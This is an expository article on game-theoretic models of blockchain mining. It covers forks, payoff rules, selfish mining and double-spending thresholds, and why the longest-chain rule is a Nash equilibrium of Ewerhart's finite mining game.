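# Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in blockchain consensus games where rewards are settled at the end

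## Blocks, forks, late payment and the two equilibrium concepts

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers jointly store and extend, with no bank or registry to decide which version is right. The best-known example is Bitcoin, which began in 2009. People who extend the record earn newly created coins, but only if the network ends up accepting what they added, so they all have to guess what the others will accept. Game theorists model this as a game of many stages with payoffs at the end. They ask whether participants who care only about their earnings will follow the protocol, the system's set of rules.

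### The record and who extends it

The record grows as blocks are added, each containing a bundle of transactions and a short header. Each header includes a hash of the previous block's header (Bitcoin developers' guide, *Block Chain*). A hash is a random-looking number that a fixed procedure computes from data, and even a slight change to the data produces a different number. A new block's parent is the block whose hash it contains. Anyone who wants to change an old transaction must therefore redo the block that holds it and every block since.

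Bitcoin uses proof of work to decide who adds the next block. Nakamoto pointed out in *Bitcoin* (2008), the paper that introduced the system, that one vote per internet address would fail because anyone able to collect many addresses could outvote everybody else. Under proof of work, participants called miners have no shortcut, so they keep changing a spare field in the block's header and hashing the header until the result falls below a target. If the target were half the largest possible hash, one try in two would succeed. The real target is far lower, and the software resets it every 2,016 blocks so that the whole network finds a block about every ten minutes.

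Biais, Bisière and colleagues (2018), in *The blockchain folk theorem*, give the rate at which miner m finds blocks as

θₘ = (1/X) · hₘ / Σhᵢ

where hₘ is the number of tries the miner makes per unit of time, the sum runs over all miners, and X is the target time between blocks. The probability that m finds the next block is θₘ divided by the sum of everyone's rates, which comes to hₘ/Σhᵢ, the miner's share of all the computing. That share is the miner's mining power, α. A miner with a tenth of the machines finds the next block with probability 0.1 however long the search has already lasted, because past failures bring success no closer. Nor does the probability depend on which block the miner is trying to extend. Choosing a parent leaves the odds of finding a block alone and changes only what the block will be worth.

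Under proof of stake, the protocol draws the maker of the next block at random, and a participant's chances rise with their holdings of the blockchain's own currency rather than with their computing power. Biais and colleagues left it out in 2018 because no major decentralised network used it then, but Ethereum, the largest blockchain after Bitcoin, switched to it in September 2022. One model can often cover both methods. In *Rational Censorship Attack*, Yeo and Zhang (2025) give each participant one number that fixes their chance of making the next block, and interpret it as computing power under proof of work and as stake under proof of stake.

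### Forks and double spending

Hash links allow two blocks to have the same parent, and the chain then forks. This often happens by accident, because a block takes time to reach every miner, and one who has not yet received it may find a competing block. Nakamoto's rule is to build on whichever block arrived first, save the other branch, and switch to it if it becomes longer. The next block usually resolves the fork.

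Under the longest-chain rule, miners always build on the last block of the longest public chain, and in a tie they stay with the branch they saw first. The Nakamoto Institute's *Bitcoin Paper Errata and Details* notes that "longest" in Bitcoin's software now means the chain with the most total work, which is the same chain if all blocks have equal difficulty. The rule also determines which path through the tree of blocks counts as the accepted record. Any rule that does this is a fork-choice rule, and the path it selects is the canonical chain. A valid block that ends up off the canonical chain is an orphaned block. Bitcoin's programmers often call it "stale" instead, because they also use "orphan" for a block whose parent they have not received.

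Forks matter to ordinary users because they make it possible to double spend, that is, to use the same coins for two payments. Each Bitcoin payment spends outputs of earlier transactions, and the software does not allow an output to be spent twice in one chain, so the two payments can only appear on separate branches. Suppose a miner buys something, the payment goes into block B, and the seller ships the goods. The miner can then build a rival block on B's parent, leaving the payment out, and try to make that branch the longer one. If it becomes longer, B is orphaned and the miner has both the goods and the coins.

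Nakamoto calculated that an attacker with a share q of the computing power, against p = 1 − q for everyone else, eventually catches up from z blocks behind with probability (q/p)ᶻ if q is below p, and with certainty otherwise. The seller does not know how many blocks the attacker found during the wait, and allowing for that raises the risk. With q at 10%, an attack on a seller who waits for five further blocks succeeds with a probability of about 0.09%. With q at 30%, the probability is nearly 18%, and the seller has to wait for 24 blocks to bring it below 0.1%.

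All of this assumes that everyone except the attacker follows the longest-chain rule, but they need a reason to do so. In a short section on incentives, Nakamoto argues that even an attacker with most of the computing power "ought to find it more profitable to play by the rules". This is a conjecture about what selfish players would choose, and the paper does not model that choice.

### Why payment comes late

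The first transaction in each Bitcoin block, called the coinbase transaction, pays the block's creator new coins plus the fees that users attached to their payments. If the block is orphaned, the creator loses the reward, because the canonical chain does not include that transaction. The value of a miner's reward therefore depends on which blocks other miners later build on.

Bitcoin's rules prevent anyone from spending the output of a coinbase transaction until at least 100 further blocks have followed, which takes nearly seventeen hours at ten minutes a block. *Block Chain* explains that without this delay, a miner could spend the reward from a block that later turned out to be stale. Whoever had accepted those coins as payment would then lose them.

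Biais and colleagues recount how, in March 2013, a bug made miners on version 0.7 of the Bitcoin software reject a block that miners on version 0.8 had accepted, and the two groups built separate branches. The 0.8 branch was longer. After a hurried online discussion, BTC Guild, one of the largest mining pools (groups of miners who work together and share the proceeds), went back to version 0.7, and that branch overtook the other. The repair took about eight hours. More than 24 blocks on the 0.8 branch became orphans, and their miners, including BTC Guild, lost the rewards. Because of the hundred-block delay, none of those rewards could yet be spent. The miners who lost them had been extending the longest chain their software recognised, but they went unpaid because enough other miners worked on the 0.7 branch.

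A miner who already holds rewards on a branch has a reason to keep that branch alive, which Biais and colleagues call a vested interest. The longer the miner must wait to sell the rewards, the longer that reason lasts.

Models usually simplify the rolling delay into a single settlement date. Players add blocks over a horizon of T stages, then the game ends, the fork-choice rule picks the canonical chain, and players collect rewards for their blocks on it. Biais and colleagues instead give each miner a random date at which that miner sells everything earned so far and leaves. In both cases, a player decides where to build long before learning what the decision pays.

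### Plans, histories and Nash equilibrium

Game theorists model such situations as extensive-form games, which are trees of possible moves. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, an extensive-form game has to specify the players, the order in which they move, the actions open to them at each point, what the mover knows at that point, the probabilities of any chance events, and the payoffs at every end point. Selten's *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames* (1994) describes a version that suits mining well. At each stage the players choose simultaneously, knowing everything that happened at earlier stages. A random mechanism may also move, and a payoff function assigns each player a number once play is over.

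In the mining version, every miner picks an existing block as a parent at each stage. Chance then draws one miner, with probabilities given by mining power, and that miner's block joins the record under the chosen parent. After T stages, the canonical chain determines the payoffs. The tree of blocks contains only the blocks created so far, whereas the game tree contains every possible course of play. Each point in the game tree therefore corresponds to a tree of blocks and the order in which it grew. Selten's assumption that everyone knows the past is restrictive, and it fails when miners withhold blocks, keeping them secret after finding them.

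A strategy specifies a choice for every situation in which the player might have to move, including situations that the strategy itself would prevent. *A Survey on Applications of Game Theory in Blockchain* (Liu, Luong et al., 2019) gives an example with two miners and two competing chains. Miner 1 picks a chain, and miner 2 sees that choice before picking. Miner 1 has two strategies, one for each chain. Miner 2's strategy must cover both of miner 1's possible choices, so miner 2 has four: always pick chain 1, always pick chain 2, pick the same chain as miner 1, or pick the other chain. The longest-chain rule is a strategy in this sense because it selects a block to build on for any possible record of blocks.

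A Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, is a profile of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In symbols, with uᵢ for player i's expected payoff and s₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone else, the profile s* is a Nash equilibrium if

uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s*₋ᵢ)

for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ. The condition covers deviations by one player at a time, so it offers no protection against a group of miners who change course together. A game may also have several Nash equilibria.

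The inequality compares payoffs from the start of the game. Situations that arise when everyone plays the proposed strategies are on the path, and those that arise only after someone deviates are off the path. A player's off-path plans can deter others from deviating, but they don't reduce the player's own payoff because they are never carried out. A Nash equilibrium can therefore depend on plans that players would not carry out if someone deviated.

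### An empty threat

Selten's standard illustration is a chain store with branches in twenty towns. In each town one local business could open a rival shop, and the chain would then have to choose between sharing the market and starting a price war. Suppose that in a single town the payoffs are these:

| Local business | Chain store's response | Payoff to local business | Payoff to chain store |
|---|---|---|---|
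| Stays out | none needed | 1 | 5 |
| Enters | Shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Enters | Starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

"Enter" together with "share if anyone enters" is a Nash equilibrium, because the entrant would get 1 instead of 2 by staying out and the chain would get 0 instead of 2 by fighting. "Stay out" together with "fight if anyone enters" is also a Nash equilibrium. The entrant would get 0 instead of 1 by entering, and the chain gets 5 whatever it plans to do, since nobody enters. The threat doesn't have to be certain. If the chain would fight with probability f, the entrant's expected payoff from entering is 2(1 − f), which is no better than the 1 it gets by staying out when f is at least one half.

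If the business enters anyway, the chain gets 0 by fighting and 2 by not fighting, so it has no reason to carry out its threat.

Selten's remedy was to apply Nash's condition to parts of the game as well as to the whole. A subgame is everything that can follow from a given point, treated as its own game, provided that all the players know the point has been reached. A strategy profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if its strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that are never reached when the players follow the profile. In the town example, the choice after entry is a subgame with one player and one decision. "Fight" is not an equilibrium of that subgame, so the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is "enter" with "share".

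Backward induction finds subgame-perfect equilibria in a finite game. It starts with the last decisions, marks the best choice at each, and works back one step at a time, marking the best choice given what will follow. If players move simultaneously at some stage, it solves that stage as a small game and uses the equilibrium payoffs to solve the stage before. Applied to all twenty towns, the method has the chain share the market in every one. In town 20 the chain has no later entrants to deter, so it shares. A price war in town 19 therefore cannot deter the entrant in town 20, so the chain shares in town 19 too, and the same argument applies back to town 1. Most people would expect a real chain to fight early and earn a reputation, and Selten himself called the result a paradox.

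Selten was cautious about using such results as forecasts. He noted in his lecture that experienced experimental subjects cooperate until shortly before the end of a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though subgame perfection rules out cooperation in every round. So subgame perfection is best used to test whether calculating players would believe a plan, and is a weaker guide to what people do.

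The argument about the twenty towns also needs a known last town, because backward induction starts from the last stage. Subgame perfection does not need one, since Selten's definition requires an equilibrium in every subgame and does not refer to a final one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's conclusion that subgame perfection does not apply to indefinitely repeated games is therefore too strong. Selten's framework includes games with no fixed limit on their length, provided that after some number of stages the chance of stopping never falls below a fixed positive level.

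The one-shot deviation principle avoids the need to check every alternative strategy in every subgame, which would be hopeless in a long game. In a finite game where everyone sees past moves, a strategy profile is subgame perfect exactly when no player, at any point, gains by changing one action and then returning to their original strategy. Suppose some longer deviation raises a player's payoff. If its last departure from the original strategy brings no gain from where it occurs, the player can drop it and lose nothing. Repeating this with each earlier departure either finds one that is profitable by itself or removes them all, which contradicts the assumption that the deviation was profitable. The condition must also hold at points off the equilibrium path. A miner who plans to start a private branch and extend it six times departs from the longest-chain rule repeatedly, and the later departures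 take place in positions that exist only because of the earlier ones.

Some blockchain models restrict the set of equilibria further by using Markov perfect equilibrium, a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which strategies depend only on the current state. In the model of Biais and colleagues, the state consists of the tree of blocks with the name of the miner who found each one, the number of miners working on each branch, and a random public signal that lets players coordinate. A miner's strategy can depend on any of these, but not on past behavior that they don't reflect.

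Like the chain store's plan, the longest-chain rule includes instructions for a situation, here a fork, that doesn't occur if everyone follows the rule and news travels instantly. Models differ on whether miners would obey those instructions when they have rewards at stake on the branch they are supposed to abandon. Biais and colleagues find that mining the longest chain is a Markov perfect equilibrium, but there are others, some of which involve forks. In Christian Ewerhart's finite game, the same rule is a Nash equilibrium but not subgame perfect.

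## How a place on the final chain becomes a payoff

Whether a miner would give up a branch depends on what the blocks on it will earn, and game theorists calculate those earnings in several ways. Forking is never profitable under one formula but is profitable for any large enough miner under another.

### From finds to a canonical chain

After T stages, in each of which miner i finds the block with probability αᵢ, the tree holds T blocks, not counting the first block, which the protocol supplies. The fork-choice rule picks the canonical chain C, and a payment rule turns C into a number for each player:

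finds and choices → tree of blocks → canonical chain C → payments

Arenas, Reutter and colleagues (2020), in *Cryptocurrency Mining Games with Economic Discount and Decreasing Rewards*, write such trees compactly by naming each block after the owners of all the blocks on the path to it. For example, JK is a block that K found on top of one of J's.

Azouvi, McCorry and Meiklejohn (2018), in *Betting on Blockchain Consensus with Fantômette*, give a more general account of the later steps. Their fork-choice rule scores every chain and picks the one with the highest score; under the longest-chain rule, the score is the chain's length. A second function labels each block winner, loser or neutral, and these labels determine the rewards. They also assume that some users create no blocks but check everyone else's and reject invalid ones, so even a hostile player has to produce valid blocks.

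Take a game of five stages with three miners, J, K and I, who find blocks in the order J, K, I, J, I. K builds on J's first block and J then builds on K's. Miner I ignores them and starts a rival branch from the first block of all. The result is this tree:

Branch A: first block ← J ← K ← J

Branch B: first block ← I ← I

Branch A is longer, so it is the canonical chain, and both of miner I's blocks are orphans.

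### Counts, shares and burial

Write Bᵢ for the set of blocks that miner i found, and leave the first block out of C. The block-count payoff is

uᵢ = |C ∩ Bᵢ|

that is, the number of i's blocks on the canonical chain. In *Finite blockchain games*, Ewerhart (2020) fixes the horizon in advance and rewards miners for the blocks that eventually join the longest chain. In the example, J earns 2, K earns 1 and miner I earns nothing, despite having found as many blocks as J.

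The share payoff divides the count by the length of the chain:

uᵢ = |C ∩ Bᵢ| / |C|

J now gets 2/3, K gets 1/3 and miner I gets 0. Some models count the first block in the chain's length, which would reduce J's share to 2/4, but the difference shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer.

A third kind of payment rule reflects the delay before miners can spend their rewards. The simplest version counts only i's blocks on C that have at least d blocks above them. With d = 2, only J's first block earns anything, because K's block has one block above it and J's second has none.

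| Payment rule, five-block tree | J | K | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block count | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Share | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Count, at least 2 blocks deep | 1 | 0 | 0 |

*Blockchain Mining Games* (Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues, 2016) uses a stricter version. At each height in the tree, only the first block to have a descendant d generations later earns a reward, and the rewarded blocks must form a path from the tree's first block. Once a block qualifies, its siblings and everything built on them can never earn a reward. With d = 2, J's first block qualifies at stage 4, when J finds the third block of branch A. Miner I's block at stage 5 therefore comes too late to earn anything, even if branch B later becomes long enough to win under the simpler version.

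Arenas and colleagues object that paying only the first block to reach the required depth d means "artificially nullifying the incentive to engage in long races". The objection is fair, since Bitcoin's hundred-block delay stops miners from spending a reward but doesn't stop a longer branch from cancelling it. Kiayias and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by analysing the game with d set to infinity, so that no branch is ever safe. Koutsoupias, Lazos and colleagues (2019) do the same in *Blockchain Mining Games with Pay Forward* and note that it gives an attacker extra power. If the longest-chain rule is a miner's best reply when d is infinite, it is also the best reply for any finite d. The converse doesn't hold, because a fork that is profitable when d is infinite may fail when rivals can lock in their rewards.

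### Ties at the end of the game

If the game has a sixth stage, and miner I finds the block and puts it on branch B, both branches are three blocks long. During play, a tie like this usually lasts only until someone finds the next block, but here the game is over, so the payment rule has to resolve the tie.

Under a first-seen rule, branch A wins because it reached length three two stages earlier. Ferreira and Weinberg (2021), in *Proof-of-Stake Mining Games with Perfect Randomness*, define the longest chain this way, giving ties to the block published first. Mueller-Frank, Pan and Tamuz (2026), in *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining*, average the payoff over all the longest chains. Arenas and colleagues pay only for the part that the tied chains have in common, reasoning that miners can at least count on that part. Under their rule, nobody earns anything here because the two branches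 have only the first block in common, and a miner's share would be zero divided by zero.

| Block counts after the tie | J | K | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-seen branch wins | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Later branch wins | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average of the two | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Shared part only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tie-breaking rule also affects what miners do before the end. At the start of stage 6, miner I has to choose a parent and expects J and K to extend branch A. If J or K finds the block, miner I gets nothing either way. If miner I finds it, putting it on branch A earns 1, while putting it on branch B earns 0 under the first-seen rule, 3/2 under averaging and 3 if the later branch wins. So a miner who cares only about the block count should give up the fork under the first-seen rule and continue it under the other two. If only the shared part earns rewards, a block on branch B also earns 0, so miner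 I should join branch A.

A rule for settling payments in a tie is different from a rule about where to build next. Arenas and colleagues, for example, have each miner build on the tied branch that holds more of their own blocks, whereas the longest-chain rule ignores who owns the blocks.

### Games with no last stage

Many models let the game run forever, and the most common payoff is then the long-run share:

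uᵢ = lim inf (as T → ∞) of |C_T ∩ Bᵢ| / |C_T|

where C_T is the canonical chain after T stages. The limit inferior is the lowest level to which the share keeps returning. If a miner's share swings between 0.2 and 0.6 forever, the payoff is 0.2. Mueller-Frank and colleagues explain that an ordinary limit won't do because some strategies never let the share settle. A miner might, for instance, cause ever longer branches to replace one another. Players compare the expected value of this quantity, averaged over the luck of the draw.

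*Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin* (Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar, 2015) also defines the payoff as a limit inferior, and its model excludes attackers who wait forever without publishing their blocks or giving up. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2018) point out in *On profitability of selfish mining* that the limit exists for attacks that repeat in cycles of finite expected length, so using the limit inferior instead of the limit makes no difference in those cases.

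No finite number of blocks can change a miner's long-run share, so losing the first thousand blocks doesn't lower their payoff. Changing one action and then returning to the original strategy gains exactly zero, even if making the same change every time would be profitable. The one-shot deviation principle therefore fails in these games, as Mueller-Frank and colleagues note, and a proof of equilibrium has to consider whole strategies.

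Arenas and colleagues take a different route and discount the future. In their model a miner's payoff is

uᵢ = (1 − β) · Σₜ βᵗ · E[rᵢ(t)]

where rᵢ(t) is a constant c times the number of i's blocks on the chain after t finds, E stands for the expected value, and β, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. Because rᵢ(t) counts old blocks again at every stage, each block works like a deposit that pays interest only while it stays on the chain. A block that joins at stage k and stays forever is worth cβᵏ. If it drops out at stage m, it is worth only c(βᵏ − βᵐ). With β = 0.9, J's first block in the example would be worth 0.9c if it were never displaced. If the tie at stage 6 removed it for good, it would be worth about 0.37c.

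A miner with this payoff always cares about old blocks. That suits people who hold their coins for years, but it less obviously suits a company that has to sell them to pay for electricity. Arenas and colleagues describe the payoff as a limiting case and concede that running costs are hard to add to their model.

If everyone follows the rule, miner i's expected payoff is αᵢcβ/(1 − β). Arenas and colleagues prove that no player can get more than this under any combination of strategies, however much mining power they have. Following the rule is therefore a Nash equilibrium even if one miner has most of the mining power.

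### Rewards that shrink

Bitcoin's reward for a new block halves every 210,000 blocks. To approximate this smoothly, Arenas and colleagues multiply the reward at each height by a constant factor δ, slightly below 1, so a block at height h earns cδʰ instead of c. When everyone follows the rule, a miner expects αᵢcβδ/(1 − βδ). They set δ to match Bitcoin's halvings and β to match a real interest rate of 2% a year, then look for forks that are profitable for one miner when everyone else follows the rule.

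A miner who contests every block that rivals find and never gives up needs more than 49.98% of the mining power to earn more than by following the rule. The threshold falls to 46.7% if the miner tries to replace only the rivals' latest block and gives up once their branch has grown by more than four blocks since the fork.

When rewards shrink with height, orphaning a rival's block keeps the chain shorter, so later blocks sit at lower heights and earn slightly more. This advantage is zero when all heights pay the same. Shrinking rewards also mean that all the blocks that will ever exist pay a finite total, here about 303,000 times the first reward. At 2% interest, a miner discounts the future much more slowly than the rewards decline, so the miner's payoff depends mostly on its share of that total.

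### What a rival's orphaned block is worth

A miner with 60% of the mining power who builds only on their own blocks shows the difference between a count and a share. Their branch eventually becomes and stays the longest. Of every 100 blocks found, about 60 are theirs and end up on the chain, the same number as if they had followed the rule. Their count is unchanged, but their share rises from 60% to 100%. Mueller-Frank and colleagues use this strategy to show that, when the payoff is the long-run share, such a miner gets everything in every equilibrium.

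Orphaning a rival's block leaves a miner's own block count unchanged but raises the miner's share of the final chain, because the chain is shorter. The miners' counts add up to T when every block is on the chain and to less when some are orphaned, so forks reduce the total reward when miners are paid by count. Shares always add up to 1, so one miner can gain share only if others lose it.

The trade-off has a simple form. If the canonical chain holds x of a miner's blocks and y of everyone else's, the miner's share exceeds some level ρ exactly when

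(1 − ρ)x − ρy > 0

so each of the miner's own blocks is worth 1 − ρ and each rival block on the chain costs ρ. Sapirshtein and colleagues use a similar device in their search for the best strategy. They guess a value of ρ, solve the easier problem with ordinary additive rewards, and know the guess is right when the best achievable score is zero.

A miner who follows the rule gets a share of α, so we set ρ = α. Losing one of their own blocks then lowers the miner's payoff by 1 − α, and orphaning a rival's block raises it by α. A miner with 30% of the mining power does better than by following the rule if they lose fewer than three blocks for every seven they orphan. At best, the miner loses no blocks and each one displaces a rival block, which gives a share of α/(1 − α), the upper bound that Sapirshtein and colleagues prove. This bound is one half for a miner with a third of the mining power.

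The choice of payoff can change the equilibrium even when nobody hides a block. Kiayias and colleagues use shares as payoffs, and in their game where miners must publish at once, they found by experiment that forking becomes profitable for a miner with about 42% of the mining power. Arenas and colleagues also assume immediate publication, but under their constant rewards forking is never profitable.

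### Difficulty adjustment

Miners pay for electricity with coins, and a larger share of a smaller total may buy less of it, so a share is an odd thing for a business to maximise. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco complain that earlier work on withholding adopted the share without justifying it, and argue that income per unit of time matters instead. Since the machines run constantly under every strategy, the cost per hour is the same, and the most profitable strategy is the one with the highest reward per hour. They prove that without difficulty adjustment no strategy earns more per hour than following the protocol.

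Bitcoin does adjust the difficulty, though, which changes the calculation. Suppose a miner with 30% of the mining power starts orphaning other people's blocks. Out of every 100 blocks found, the miner loses 5 of their own and orphans 17 belonging to others. The chain keeps the remaining 78, of which 25 are the miner's. At first, the miner earns less than the 30 blocks they would have earned by following the rule.

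But orphans don't count towards the 2,016 blocks between one reset of the difficulty and the next, so a period that should last two weeks now takes nearly 18 days. The software responds by making blocks easier to find, until the chain again grows by one block every ten minutes. In the time it used to take to find 100 blocks, the chain now gains 100 blocks instead of 78, and the miner owns about 32 of them. The miner fell 129 blocks behind in the first period and needs about 44 more days to catch up, so it is better off after almost nine weeks.

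*Profit lag and alternate network mining* (2020) gives the general speed-up as 1/(r_pool + r_others), where r_pool and r_others are the fractions of all blocks found that end up on the chain for the attacker and for everyone else. In the example this is 1/0.78, or about 1.28. In one case in the paper, selfish mining (withholding blocks and releasing them at chosen moments) becomes profitable only at the fifth adjustment, after roughly ten weeks. *Mining Power Destruction Attacks in the Presence of Petty-Compliant Mining Pools* (2025) describes a shorter wait, for a pool with 29% of the mining power whose losses turn into a gain a couple of weeks after the attack begins.

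After the difficulty adjusts, elapsed time determines the number of blocks on the chain, and a miner's income is proportional to their share of those blocks. This is the best argument for share payoffs in proof of work, and Ferreira and Weinberg trace it to the paper by Eyal and Sirer that introduced selfish mining. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco accept it for attacks whose cycles are short compared with the adjustment period.

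Other justifications are weaker. Mueller-Frank and colleagues correctly observe that the number of blocks is an arbitrary unit, which a protocol change could rescale much as a company splits its shares. But rescaling multiplies everyone's count by the same factor, and it doesn't by itself explain why a miner would benefit from orphaning someone else's block. That explanation requires a fixed total reward. Sapirshtein and colleagues suggest that attackers want a better return on investment than their competitors get, which makes sense if the aim is to drive those competitors out.

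Proof of stake needs a separate argument for using shares as payoffs, because it has no difficulty to adjust. Ferreira and Weinberg assume that a source of random numbers picks block makers at a fixed rate, whatever has happened on the chain. In their account, shares matter because a participant who collects more than their proportion of the new coins owns a growing fraction α of all coins and so creates more of the later blocks. Their formal game nevertheless holds α constant. They defend this as a good approximation over short periods, but their reason for using shares depends on α changing over the long run.

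### Choosing a measure for a fixed horizon

If the game settles after a fixed number of finds, the right payoff is usually the number of blocks a miner has on the final chain, rather than its share of them. A horizon of 100 finds is only about a twentieth of a difficulty adjustment period. Orphaning a rival's block can't make later blocks come faster before the payoffs settle, so the miner gains nothing from it. A share payoff at stage T would still reward the miner, even though the benefit arrives only if the attack goes on for weeks.

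The rule for ending the game also matters. If the game ended when the canonical chain reached a fixed length L, instead of after T finds, each miner's count would be L times their share, so the two measures would rank every strategy the same way. Orphaned blocks would then prolong the game and give everyone more chances to find blocks, whereas with a fixed T every orphan uses up one of the finds.

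## Why the longest-chain rule is a Nash equilibrium of the finite game

Christian Ewerhart's *Finite blockchain games* (*Economics Letters*) studies mining games with a known last stage, whereas most economists who model mining let the game go on forever. Ewerhart shows that the longest-chain rule and conservative mining are both pure-strategy Nash equilibria of this finite game, meaning that no miner chooses at random.

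The model and proof below are reconstructed from Ewerhart's two main assumptions, a fixed horizon and payment for blocks on the longest chain, and may differ in detail from the originals. The proof holds whether a miner has 1% or 90% of the mining power.

### The game

At each of T stages, all miners see the whole tree and choose parents simultaneously. Chance then draws one miner, whose block joins the tree in public. If branches tie at the end, the first-seen branch wins. Miner i's payoff is |C ∩ Bᵢ|, the number of its blocks on the final chain C. This payoff assumes that every block on C earns the same reward, miners have no other income, and mining costs the same whichever parent they choose.

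Conservative mining has no settled definition. In the reconstruction, a conservative miner starts from the first block, follows the older branch at every fork, and builds on the last block it reaches. A conservative miner and a longest-chain miner behave identically until a younger branch overtakes an older one. The longest-chain miner then switches to the younger branch, while the conservative miner stays on the older one, however far behind it falls.

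### Nobody can expect more than αT

Let Nᵢ be the number of blocks that miner i finds during the game. At every stage, miner i finds the next block with probability αᵢ, regardless of the shape of the tree or which parents the miners have chosen. The expected value of Nᵢ is therefore αᵢT under every combination of strategies.

A miner can only receive payment for blocks that they found, so

uᵢ = |C ∩ Bᵢ| ≤ Nᵢ

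and miner i's expected payoff is at most αᵢT.

Suppose everyone follows the longest-chain rule. The game starts with a single block and each new block extends the end of the chain, so the chain never forks. All T blocks end up on C, so uᵢ = Nᵢ and miner i expects αᵢT. A miner with 60% of the power in a game of 100 stages expects 60 blocks by following the rule and at most 60 by doing anything else. Since no miner can expect more by deviating, the rule is a Nash equilibrium.

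The inequality uᵢ ≤ Nᵢ holds for every sequence of draws, not just on average, so even a miner who knew in advance who would find each block could not profit from a fork. A miner who dislikes risk has no reason to deviate either. Neither does a group of miners who pool their income, because the group's blocks on C cannot outnumber the blocks it finds. Hiding blocks and publishing them later doesn't help, since a hidden block still counts as one of the T finds. Because the bound applies under all strategies, no other strategy profile could give any miner more than the longest-chain rule does.

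Nakamoto conjectured that an attacker with most of the computing power would do better to follow the rules. In this game, such a miner does at least as well by following them, and a short example shows what a miner loses by forking.

Suppose T = 3 and a rival finds the first block. A miner with power α can follow the rule and build on that block, or fork by building next to it. A miner who forks gives up if a rival finds the second block and otherwise continues on the new branch. Everyone else follows the rule.

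| Finds in stages 2 and 3 | Probability | Blocks, rule | Blocks, fork | Share, rule | Share, fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner, miner | α² | 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Miner, rival | α(1 − α) | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Rival, miner | α(1 − α) | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Rival, rival | (1 − α)² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Forking never earns the miner more blocks than following the longest-chain rule, and it earns fewer when the miner finds the second block and a rival finds the third. For a miner with a share α of the mining power, the expected loss is α(1 − α) blocks, or 0.24 of a block when α is 60%.

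### Blocks found at the same moment

Accidental forks orphan some blocks even if everyone follows the rule. The payoff from following the rule is then slightly below the maximum, so a player could gain a little by deviating.

*Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2022) proves that following Bitcoin's protocol is an approximate Nash equilibrium of a game of this kind. Miners earn a fixed reward for each block on the chain that an outside observer accepts at the end of a finite run. Time passes in short slots, and news reaches everyone by the end of each slot. Each attempt at a block succeeds with a small probability δ, so two miners can succeed in the same slot. No miner can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating from the protocol, and ε is of the order of δ².

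The gain seems to be so small because a deviator could only win back blocks lost in collisions. Karakostas and colleagues show that, when everyone follows the protocol, any block found in a slot where no other miner succeeds is sure to reach the final chain. A collision takes two successes in one slot. With one-second slots and a block every ten minutes, that happens in about one slot in 720,000, or about once every eight days.

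### Where the argument stops working

The proof relies on the assumptions that miners are paid per block, that nobody's choices can change the horizon, that rewards are equal, that double spending earns no profit, and that costs don't depend on where a miner builds. The three-stage fork shows what happens when most of these assumptions don't hold.

If miners care about their share of the final chain, the last two columns of the table apply. Forking raises the miner's share by 1/3 with probability α² and lowers it by 1/3 with probability α(1 − α), so it raises the expected share whenever α is above one half. At α = 60%, forking after the rival's first block raises the miner's expected share from 0.40 to 0.44, although it lowers their expected number of blocks from 1.2 to 0.96.

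In an endless game, a majority miner can take the whole reward, so the longest-chain rule is not a Nash equilibrium. *Undetectable Selfish Mining* (2023) describes this as folklore from Nakamoto's paper. Smaller miners can also gain by deviating. *Blockchain Mining Games* proves that when payoffs are shares of the reward and blocks are published immediately, always mining at the deepest level of the tree is an equilibrium if no miner has more than about 36.1% of the power, the solution of 2p² = (1 − p)³. The exact threshold is between that figure and 45.5%.

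The ceiling αT assumes that strategies cannot change the number of blocks found. Suppose instead that the game ends when the canonical chain has two blocks after the first one, and that a rival has found one of them. A miner with 60% of the power who follows the rule expects 0.6 of a block, because only one block remains to be found. If the miner forks and finds the next block, the branches tie at one block each and the game continues for another stage. The miner wins both draws with probability 0.36 and then earns two blocks, so forking gives an expected 0.72 blocks, more than following the rule.

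A random horizon doesn't cause this problem as long as the end date doesn't depend on what miners do. The ceiling then becomes α times the expected number of stages, and Biais and colleagues use a similar bound for miners who leave at random dates. The horizon can also be infinite if miners care about blocks per find. *The Convergence Rates of Blockchain Mining Games* (Jofré, Pardo and colleagues, 2021) restates an earlier result that two miners who maximise long-run revenue per find, with no difficulty adjustment, are in equilibrium when both mine at the deepest level. Dividing the ceiling by T gives the same result for any number of miners, because nobody can average more than α blocks per find.

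**Equal rewards.** Suppose that the reward shrinks by a factor δ from one height to the next. A successful fork moves the miner's two blocks from heights 2 and 3 down to heights 1 and 2, and the three-stage fork pays if

α > δ / (1 + δ − δ²)

With δ = 1 the right-hand side is 1, so no miner forks. If the reward halves at every height, any miner with more than 40% of the mining power gains by forking. Bitcoin's reward shrinks so slowly that this fork would pay only for a miner with almost all the power. However, Arenas and colleagues found lower thresholds for attacks in endless games.

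**Double spending.** Suppose that the rival's first block contains the miner's payment for some goods, and that the seller ships them as soon as the block appears. The fork now also wins back the payment if it succeeds. Let V be the value of the payment, measured in block rewards. The fork gains V with probability α² and loses one block with probability α(1 − α), so it pays if

V > (1 − α)/α

The fork is worthwhile for a miner with 30% of the power only if the payment is worth more than 2⅓ block rewards, and for a miner with 10% only if it is worth more than nine. For any miner, some payment is large enough to make the fork worthwhile, so a bound on block rewards alone cannot rule out double spending.

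In *Cryptocurrency is accounting coordination*, Barros, Bertolai and Carrijo (2023) study a mining game in which miners may hide blocks and double spend. Nobody double spends in their equilibrium, but the opportunity to do so makes the equilibrium strategy less attractive, and this effect grows with the average time between blocks.

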